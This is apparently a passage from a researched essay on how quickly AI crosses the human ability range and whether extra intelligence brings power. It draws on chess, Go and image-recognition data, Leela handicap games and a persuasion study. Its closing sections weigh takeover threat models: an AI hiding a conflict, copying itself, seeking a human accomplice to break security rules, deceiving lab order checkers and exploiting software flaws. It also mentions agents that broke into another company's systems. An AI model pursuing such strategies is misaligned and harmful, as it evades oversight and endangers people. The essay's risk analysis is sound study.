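Under the proposal that adds 50 IQ points for every tenfold increase in compute, an IQ of 145 takes about 1.8 orders of magnitude more compute than an IQ of 55. With effective compute growing tenfold a year, AI would cross that range in 1.8 years. According to Alexander, the top supercomputer of 2016 was a hundred times faster than that of 2006, a gain of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year. At that rate, AI would take nine years to cross the same range, giving people five times as long to respond.

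### How long machines have taken

AI Impacts, a research group, looked for the dates at which programs passed a human beginner and then the best human at several tasks.

| Task | From first program to beginner | From beginner to best | Standard for "beginner" | Standard for "best" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 0 years | 49 years (1957–2006) | A rating of 800 | A rating above the human record |
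| Go | Under 19 years | Over 30 years (before 1987–2017) | Informed guesses about early programs | A win over the top-ranked player |
| English draughts | 4 or 5 years | About 38 years (1956–1994) | A successful television demonstration | Six draws with the world champion |
| StarCraft | About 0 years | About 20 years (1998–2018) | Beating someone who has just learned the game | Beating a strong professional |
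| Image recognition | Over 14 years | 3 years (2012–2015) | 81 per cent right | 94.9 per cent right |

The end points are less certain than they appear in the table. For chess, Grace takes the starting rating from an unsourced diagram. She ends the crossing in 2006, when the program Rybka reached a rating of 2902. She doesn't use 1997, when Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, because winning one match does not prove that a program is the stronger player overall. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020), Grace found no firm date for when programs reached beginner-level play, since early programs seldom entered tournaments with people.

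The estimate of when AI entered the human range in draughts rests partly on a report that IBM's share price rose 15 points when the company showed its draughts program to shareholders. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* treats this as weak evidence that the program could at least play like a beginner. In StarCraft, a fast-moving war game, Korzekwa (2020) counts a program's win over a player who seems to have ranked 13th that year. He notes that the comparison also depends on whether the program may give commands faster than a person can.

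Image recognition is the one quick crossing in the table, and its human standards are based on the least evidence. The task was to name what was in a photograph, with five guesses allowed. Five people tried it for AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) and got between 74 and 89 per cent right. The crossing starts in 2012, when a program scored 84.7 per cent, above the five people's median of 81 per cent but below the best of them. The upper standard is the score of the better of two people who had practised on hundreds of pictures. Passing that standard on this collection did not make programs better than people at recognising images in general. AIhub's *Image recognition accuracy* (January 2024) reported that people still outperformed such programs in real-world use.

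The years AI takes to cross the human range also include periods when few people were working on a problem. In diagnosing diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, programs spent a long time in only the top part of the range. The first program, from 1996, detected 88 per cent of cases and correctly cleared 84 per cent of healthy eyes, while eye specialists averaged 82 and 95 per cent. Johnson (2018) says in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* that it took about ten years to go from that level to slightly better than experts, but her dates span about 20 years, from 1996 to late 2016, when Google's program matched eight specialists.

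Alexander used Go as evidence for a fast crossing of the human range. In September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in a fair game, and the following March AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. But those six months covered only the distance from below professional level to the top. Programs had played like human beginners about three decades earlier, so only someone who waited for a program to beat a professional would have had almost no notice.

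Chess programs' rate of improvement doesn't seem to have changed much when they reached the human level. They gained about 43 rating points a year from 1957 to 2006. After passing the human record, they gained about 47 a year until July 2020, when the best program had a rating of 3558.

### Brute force and the choice of contests

A commenter on Alexander's later essay *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017) suggested why chess programs took so long to improve. Early programs examined every sequence of moves and replies to a certain depth. If each player has about 30 legal moves, looking one move further takes 30 times the computation. With hardware improving a hundredfold per decade, a program would gain one move of depth every seven years or so. Real programs used shortcuts and gained depth faster, but they still examined far more positions than a strong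 human player, who immediately dismisses most moves. AlphaGo was better at ignoring bad moves, which the commenter thought explained its sudden jump.

The extra compute needed to go from beginner to champion therefore depends on the method. An AI with a better method could make the same improvement with much less compute, and the decades of slow progress in chess would be a poor guide to how quickly it would do so.

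The list of tasks may also be biased. Another commenter observed that people hold contests against machines only where both sides have a chance, which rules out tasks like filling in spreadsheets. The table omits mental arithmetic, where machines must have crossed the human range very quickly. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* describes an attempt to extend the list that changed direction, partly because researchers had tested programs only against experts on some tasks. AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* adds backgammon, which took about two decades, and finds few clear cases in which a crossing took years instead of decades. It also warns that board games might all be exceptions, because they pose similar problems.

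### Similar brains with different abilities

AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* argues that human ability varies widely even if people's brains are nearly identical, which would make it less strange for machines to need decades to get from the worst human performance to the best. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. A 1957 study found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. Training or motivation may explain some of these differences, but they may also explain some of the accomplishments that people have in mind when they call Einstein a genius.

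AI Impacts uses harmful mutations to explain why people with similar brains differ in ability. These mutations arise in every generation, and natural selection removes them only slowly. If everybody had the same brain design and each mutation lowered performance by 1 per cent, somebody with 100 mutations would perform 2.7 times as well as somebody with 200, with no improvement to the design. Breaking a random part makes most machines worse, but this does not mean that they were easy to build or that adding a random part would improve them. In an extreme case, a brain-dead person's brain can be built much like a healthy one, but nobody would infer that an AI could easily get from the first condition to the second.

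AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* rejects as simply wrong the inference that AI will cross the range of human intelligence quickly because human brains are similar. The objection is strong, but it doesn't establish that the crossing will be slow. AI Impacts concludes that people would differ noticeably whether or not better minds were hard to build, so we can learn little about the speed of AI progress from those differences.

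Alexander was not satisfied with mutations as an explanation, because the step from a mouse to an average person still seemed immeasurably larger than the step from that person to Einstein. He considered several alternatives in his 2017 essay. One was that the brain is specialised for tasks such as catching a ball and can play chess only by clumsily imitating a general computer. He compared this to a child whose parents have locked her powerful computer so that it runs only Minecraft, and who builds a slow calculator out of the game's blocks. Weak chess players might then be close to the worst possible level, while strong ones have found a way to use more of the brain's power.

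This would fit the contrast between board games and image recognition. Nearly everyone is good at seeing, so a trained person is only slightly better than an ordinary one, and most of the work on a program comes before it reaches the human range. Alexander thought self-driving cars were evidence against the idea. Driving uses skills that the brain is built for, but in 2017 the cars seemed stuck between the worst and the best human drivers. He also considered that the cars might be far better than people at some parts of driving and far worse at others, which would put their average within the human range.

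His boldest suggestion was to reverse the drawing with a "Zoological IQ" scale, on which a mouse might score 10, a chimp 20, a village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. People would be so far above other animals that the differences among them could be many times the gap between a mouse and a chimp. An AI that took five years to reach chimp level might need roughly another fifty to pass Einstein.

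As evidence, he used the encephalization quotient, the ratio of an animal's brain size to the size predicted from its body size. It is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimps and 7.5 for humans. The step from mouse to chimp is larger as a ratio (fivefold versus threefold), but the step from chimp to human is larger as a difference (5 points versus 2). The data don't show which comparison is right, so they can't be used to choose between his scale and Yudkowsky's drawing.

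Alexander argued that if the human range is wide, steady AI progress will take a long time to cross it in political skill or scientific planning, as it did in chess. He found this reassuring, but a wide range would also mean that evolution produced an enormous increase in intelligence in a short time. That alarmed him because it suggests that intelligence is easy to increase once the basic design exists. He compared intelligence to a hydrogen bomb, which is very hard to invent but easy to enlarge.

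### Yudkowsky's concession

In 2025 a Twitter user called the chart's tiny gap between village idiot and Einstein "completely wrong" and said this was the biggest lesson of recent years. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, "at least partially out of youthful idealism". He added that the distance was less than 7 per cent of AI's 75-year journey, and that AI had arguably reached the level of the village idiot only with GPT-4o or o1, two OpenAI models from 2024.

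Seven per cent of 75 years is just over five years. That is much faster than in chess but slower than some earlier predictions. In a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky said that AI would probably at some point leap far beyond everything else in "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". In the online discussion of his concession, a former colleague remembered him expecting AI to go from almost no capacity for intellectual work to overpowering humanity within days, weeks or months. Governments would have time to pass laws in five years but not in a few weeks.

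The 7 per cent also compares a finished period with an unfinished one, since nobody in the discussion claimed that AI had matched Einstein. But if the chart is about proportions, the figure supports it, because AI would have spent about 70 years below the human range and only a few inside it. Image recognition followed the same pattern, with more than 14 years below and three inside. The pattern was reversed in chess, where the first complete program already played like a beginner. An earlier reader had tested the proportions on language models. If GPT-2, from 2019, was about as smart as a chimp and GPT-4, from 2023, was above the village idiot, an Einstein should have followed within about a year, but none did.

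### Explanations for the slower crossing

Some people in the discussion thought Yudkowsky had conceded something the chart never claimed. They took the chart to be about how much room there is above Einstein, which could not be refuted by how many years AI spent below his level. Yudkowsky answered that his mistake had been about time. The claim about room implies that AI will not stall when it reaches the level of the best humans. Chess programs did not stall there, and by late August 2026 the best language models scored above committees of experts on tests of scientific knowledge and reasoning. Those tests do not measure how much further AI could go, especially once models get nearly every question right.

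Others blamed the shortage of writing by geniuses, which *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* also treats as an obstacle. Training on ordinary text takes a model from nothing to a roughly human level in months, but going further takes years of research. If this explanation is right, progress should be slower above the level of ordinary writers, at least where a model cannot check its own answers.

A critic replied that progress had been steady and, if anything, faster than before. Later results support the critic. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that the length of tasks models can complete had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. A correction two months later lowered some recent results by up to a fifth, too little to reverse the comparison. But most of METR's tasks are in software, where a model can often test its own work. The explanation could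 still hold for skills such as political judgement, which have no similar measure.

Models may also be using knowledge to make up for limited intelligence. One participant in the discussion suggested that they have learned so much, including procedures for solving problems, that they can compete with people despite being slow to grasp anything new. They would then move through the human range slowly, because extra knowledge improves performance less than extra intelligence does. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* contrasts a teenager, who learns to drive in under 100 hours, with Waymo's self-driving cars, which had logged millions of hours and were still working up to motorways and snow.

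If this is right, models should do best where knowledge helps most. The August 2026 results fit this prediction, since the same models did worse relative to people on abstract puzzles, though better than earlier models had. Another participant questioned whether slow learning is a basic defect. Developers of game-playing programs have had little reason to make them learn from fewer games, because a program can easily play more games against itself. These programs are also perhaps 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than a human brain, and larger networks learn more from the same data.

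If scarce data is holding models back, progress should depend on finding better material or more tasks whose answers machines can check. If models instead lack an efficient way to learn, somebody might discover one, and an AI that combined it with everything models already know could cross the rest of the human range very quickly. Years of gradual progress would then mislead us about what comes next.

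The remaining explanation is that current models were never on Yudkowsky's line. One participant argued that the models' methods are so different from human thought that it is a mistake to call them "dumb humans", but still expected the chart to come true once somebody builds a real AGI. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the line for all future machines too, so they have no reason to expect AI to cross the human range suddenly later.

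Recent models' uneven abilities make it hard to put any of them at one point on the line. Another participant doubted that AIs could yet replace even the worst members of many professions, although they were better at most of the smaller tasks involved. But the prediction about a real AGI is very hard to test. If its supporters can say that any system that improves slowly is not a real AGI, slow progress will never count as evidence against the prediction.

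### Notice at the present rate

The ladder of mathematics competitions and TrackingAI's offline test both suggest that AI has recently gained 15 to 20 IQ points a year. At that rate, going from 55 to 145 would take four and a half to six years, close to Yudkowsky's figure. With effective compute growing tenfold a year, that range would span about five orders of magnitude of compute, not two.

If AI systems made AI progress four times as fast, an ability that would have taken six years to cross the human range would take 18 months, even though people would differ as much as before. Abilities enter the range at different times, so it matters when the acceleration happens. Models outscored experts on chemistry exams while they were still poor at long projects. If persuasion or long-term planning entered the range last, after AI had begun to speed up AI research, it could cross the range fastest.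 People had years to get used to AI that wrote mediocre essays and code, but they could then have much less time to get used to AI that was a mediocre strategist.

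## How much power extra intelligence gives

A sound scale of intelligence would also measure danger only if more intelligence reliably brought more power, meaning the ability to get what one wants despite obstacles and opponents. People who expect an AI takeover usually think it does. Their critics think other things soon limit what intelligence can achieve, such as the time an experiment takes or other people's control of money and machines.

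### A message from the stars

One of the best-known arguments for large returns to intelligence is a short story. In *That Alien Message* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines an Earth where the average IQ is 140. The stars begin to brighten and dim, one per second, stopping after about four million changes. People work out that the pattern is a picture of a universe with different physics, and they have ten years to study it before the next one arrives. By the fifth picture, they can predict almost exactly what they will see.

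Much later, people conclude that the alien senders are not very intelligent and are probably running the human universe as a simulation. The people pretend to be stupid, persuade the aliens to give them internet access, and pay one alien to mix some vials that came in the post. The mixture assembles itself into microscopic machines that the people control. All this takes half a billion years for the people, which is three days for the aliens.

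Yudkowsky argues that a mind could learn far more from evidence than people do. In theory, each bit of data can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities on average, and he thinks even Einstein came nowhere near that limit. He claims that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame.

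The story gives its people an enormous advantage in speed as well as intelligence. Fitting half a billion years into three days makes them about 60 billion times as fast, whereas Amodei's "country of geniuses" thinks 10 to 100 times as fast as people. They also win by more than thought, since they read the aliens' physics papers and send orders to the aliens' laboratories.

### The falling apple

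titotal, a blogger with a doctorate in computational physics, replied in 2023 that the claim about the apple is wrong, or at least misleading. Three frames might reveal that objects exist in three dimensions and speed up as they fall. Later frames would add little, and none would show that gravity comes from mass. By Newton's law, two objects attract each other with

force = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where G is 6.67 × 10^−11, m₁ and m₂ are the masses in kilograms and r is the distance in metres. For two apples of 0.1 kg, half a metre apart, the force is about 2.7 × 10^−12 newtons. A gentle breeze pushes an apple about seven billion times as hard. In ten seconds of still air, each apple would move about a billionth of a metre towards the other, which no webcam could detect. (titotal's own figure is about ten times smaller, apparently because of a slip in arithmetic.)

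Someone who had seen only falling apples would also have simpler explanations than Newton's. The ground might pull on everything equally, or the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object about 10^25 times as heavy as an apple. To measure the attraction between ordinary objects, Henry Cavendish had to build special equipment, including a 160 kg ball and a cage to keep out the wind. Telescopes provided the evidence for general relativity by showing that Mercury's orbit shifts by about a hundredth of a degree per century more than Newton's theory predicts.

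Defenders of the story answer that the equations of general relativity are short and a few images contain millions of bits, so a mind that searched every short theory would find the right one. Yudkowsky claimed only that the mind would be considering the theory. But if the right theory is on a long list with many wrong ones, the mind cannot use it to build anything until it has an observation that distinguishes it from the others.

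titotal accepts that a real AI would not be so short of information. Language models have read about Cavendish's experiment and a great many others. For them the limit applies to new science, and nobody knows how much undiscovered technology the existing data would already support. If a new weapon depended on measurements that nobody has made, even a very intelligent AI would need a laboratory, or people willing to run one for it.

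### Research that waits for experiments

The benefit of faster thinking depends on how much of a project consists of thinking. If thinking takes up a share f of the time, and an AI thinks s times as fast as people, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

| Share of time spent thinking | AI thinks 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
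| 20% | 1.2 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Mathematics belongs near the bottom of the table, and a drug trial that follows patients for years belongs near the top. A more intelligent researcher could also choose better experiments. If it needed half as many, every figure in the last column would double, but a project that consisted mostly of waiting would still finish only two and a half times as fast.

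### Individual intelligence and human success

Introductions to AI risk often argue that humans dominate other species because they are more intelligent, and that a more intelligent AI would dominate humans in the same way. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, thinks this argument overstates the role of individual intelligence. She compares a Stone Age genius, who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with an average American who can order drinks from across the ocean. The American is more powerful because people have shared and accumulated discoveries for generations, and because banks and telephones help strangers cooperate.

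She therefore doubts that an AI somewhat smarter than a person would soon have better weapons than a whole society. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about 100,000 people several years, even with the help of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann.

Intelligence also seems to give individuals only modest power over others. Grace cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn between $6,000 and $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, or roughly $200 to $600 per point. Politicians are only slightly smarter than average, and Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, does not have much power. More intelligent species do not always control less intelligent ones either, as with elephants and gnats.

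The best reply to Grace uses her own account of human success. An AI that has read most of what people have written starts with much of their shared knowledge, and she guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing information and at coordinating. Millions of such systems working together would be more like a society than a lone genius in the Stone Age. Salaries are also a doubtful measure of power, because people earn them under rules that others enforce, so they leave out what a very able person could take by breaking those rules.

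Grace's strongest remaining point is that people decide what an AI is allowed to do. A system that cannot own property, sign contracts or vote has to work through somebody who can, and its owner will probably keep whatever it earns. An AI could steal money or deceive people into helping, but it would then have to avoid getting caught.

### Tasks with little room for improvement

*Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* lists a more extreme view, on which human intelligence already covers most of what intelligence can do. Grace guesses instead that there is a lot of room above human ability, but that how much depends on the task. For example, nobody can beat a careful player at noughts and crosses, and a genius could not make a fork twice as good as an ordinary one.

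Extra intelligence helps little with some tasks because they are too hard. Tiny errors in a weather forecast grow until they make it useless. If they double every two days, an AI that started with a thousand times more accurate picture of the weather could forecast only about 20 days further ahead. Plans that depend on how crowds, markets or wars develop may have a similar limit.

Contests are different, because a small advantage can add up over many rounds. A player with a 60 per cent chance of winning each round has about a 98 per cent chance of winning most of 101 rounds. Grace expects AI to be able to beat people in many such contests, though she adds that opponents can respond. Brilliant AI prosecutors, for example, might face equally brilliant AI defence lawyers, and people with good AI tools would be harder to beat.

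### From capability to influence

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, and reject the view that it is a separate and potentially superintelligent species. They expect its effects to depend on three stages: invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from a review on Jotwell, a legal scholarship review site, building a better language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and persuading law firms to use it is diffusion.

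A new model can be far more capable than the last one and still change little until organisations adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AGI Is Not a Milestone* (2025) that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. If they are right, a capability score could rise sharply in a month while AI's effect on the economy barely changes.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, objects that AI could differ from earlier technologies even if its impact is gradual at first. The reply grants that benchmarks do not always measure usefulness and that safety-critical industries adopt new tools slowly.

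Slow adoption limits the power that people give to AI, but it is less of an obstacle to an AI that takes power without permission. The agents that broke into another company's systems in 2026 did so even though that company was not a customer. Adoption still matters, because each business that connects a model to its bank account or machinery gives the model more to misuse. A model could therefore become more dangerous over several years without getting smarter.

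### Chess with missing pieces

The proposal that puts the takeover level at an IQ of 250 relies on the AI choosing contests that the more capable side reliably wins. But people would also choose how to compete, and those who controlled the electricity supply might try to cut off the AI's power.

Chess is a way to measure how much skill can make up for a lack of resources. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program, is rated above 3600 in ordinary chess, far above any human. Its developers have trained versions of it to play with pieces missing.

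| Leela's handicap | Human's time for the game | Opponents | Result for Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | 60 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Joel Benjamin, rated 2473 | Lost 3.5–4.5 |
| A rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Players with an average rating of 2166 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| A rook | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Top-50 grandmasters, average 2714 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
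| Its queen, in return for a knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Grandmasters and other masters, over 400 games | Only Jeffery Xiong won overall, 20–14 |

The match with Benjamin, a former United States champion, took place in January 2025, according to VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*. The rook results come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), and the queen-for-knight results from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, also lost a match to Leela 9.5 to 4.5, despite having an extra rook. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports that he had expected the rook to make more difference.

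Skill can clearly make up for a large material disadvantage, but how much depends heavily on how long the human has to think. Adjusted for its opponents' strength, Leela's performance rating was about 2909 in the fast rook games and 2321 in the slow ones. Over a 60-move game, people in the slow games had about 24 times as long to think, so each doubling of their time lowered Leela's performance by about 130 points. The project estimates that a player rated 2400 would break even in slow games. By the Elo formula, a grandmaster rated 2600 should score about 76 per cent against Leela in a slow game, but only about 14 per cent in a fast one.

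Both sides can also steer the game towards positions that suit them. Leela keeps the position complicated until its opponent makes a mistake, and nobody with an accuracy score below 97 per cent beat it in the slow rook games. Benjamin won his first two games by keeping the pawns locked together, in the kind of closed position that has long given computers trouble. Xiong had practised against a version of Leela that plays without its queen, and found this helpful.

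Winning from behind is partly a separate skill. In March 2024 an ordinary version of Leela played David Navara without one of its knights and lost 7–3. A version built for handicap games later gave the same advantage to another grandmaster, Awonder Liang, and won 9.5–4.5. Matthew Sadler, an English grandmaster, explains that keeping up the tension matters much more in such games than finding the best moves, and that Leela often has to make its position even worse to create chances. A rating from even contests may therefore be a poor guide to how an AI would do with few resources.

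### Why chess may mislead

Both chess players see the whole board, and neither can change the rules. In a real conflict, an AI would not know everything its opponents were planning and might be unable to test a plan before using it. It could not rehearse a takeover millions of times, as Leela could with games of chess. People could also cut off the AI's computers, which no move in chess allows.

Other differences favour the AI. A chess player who loses a rook cannot replace it, but an AI could earn money, copy itself or recruit people. It could also hide that a contest had begun. Nobody knows whether control of the world's armies and power stations is worth closer to a knight or to ten queens, so the handicap is harder to state than it is in chess.

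### Persuading people

An AI with few resources could try to persuade people to provide them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how persuasive AI is in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. The discussions typically lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was an AI or a person. A comparison group discussed a non-political topic with an AI.

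| Human persuaders | Shift compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| The best tenth from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the issues, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Even so, none of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was above the AI's average.

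In the fourth experiment, an AI and professional fundraisers asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence.

The AI seems to have won mainly by writing more. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

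The study is therefore better evidence of large returns to speed than of large returns to intelligence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which the amount of factual content mattered more than model size or tailoring messages to the reader. Still, an AI that ties with coached champions when held to their pace is already near the top of the human range, and it can write faster than they can.

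Most of the effect also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which could not be distinguished from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after four and a half months.

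The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers by text, with at most £1 at stake. Persuading an engineer to break security rules would be much harder, and the engineer might report the attempt. But an AI that needed only one accomplice could approach many people. If one person in 10,000 would agree, 30,000 independent conversations would give it a 95 per cent chance of finding one, provided nobody reported it first.

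### Where extra intelligence pays

Extra intelligence helps an AI most where it can act quickly, check its own work and turn a small lead into a win, and least where it has to wait for physical processes or where chance determines the result.

| Task | What extra intelligence adds | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and using software flaws | Speed, and flaws that defenders have missed | Isolated systems, and defenders with good AI |
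| Mathematics and programming | Solutions that a computer can check at once | The hardest problems |
| New drugs, materials or weapons | Better choices of experiment | Laboratories, materials and time |
| Persuasion | More arguments in less time | Access to people, their trust and fading effects |
| Long-range forecasts of wars or markets | Somewhat earlier notice | Chance, and small errors that grow |

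An AI very good at finding software flaws could do enormous damage if it had internet access and its targets took months to repair their systems. It could do much less on an isolated computer, or against defenders who had already used a similar model to find and fix the flaws. An AI equally good at designing biological viruses would be most dangerous if a laboratory would make whatever it ordered. If every laboratory checked orders carefully, the AI would also have to deceive the people checking them.
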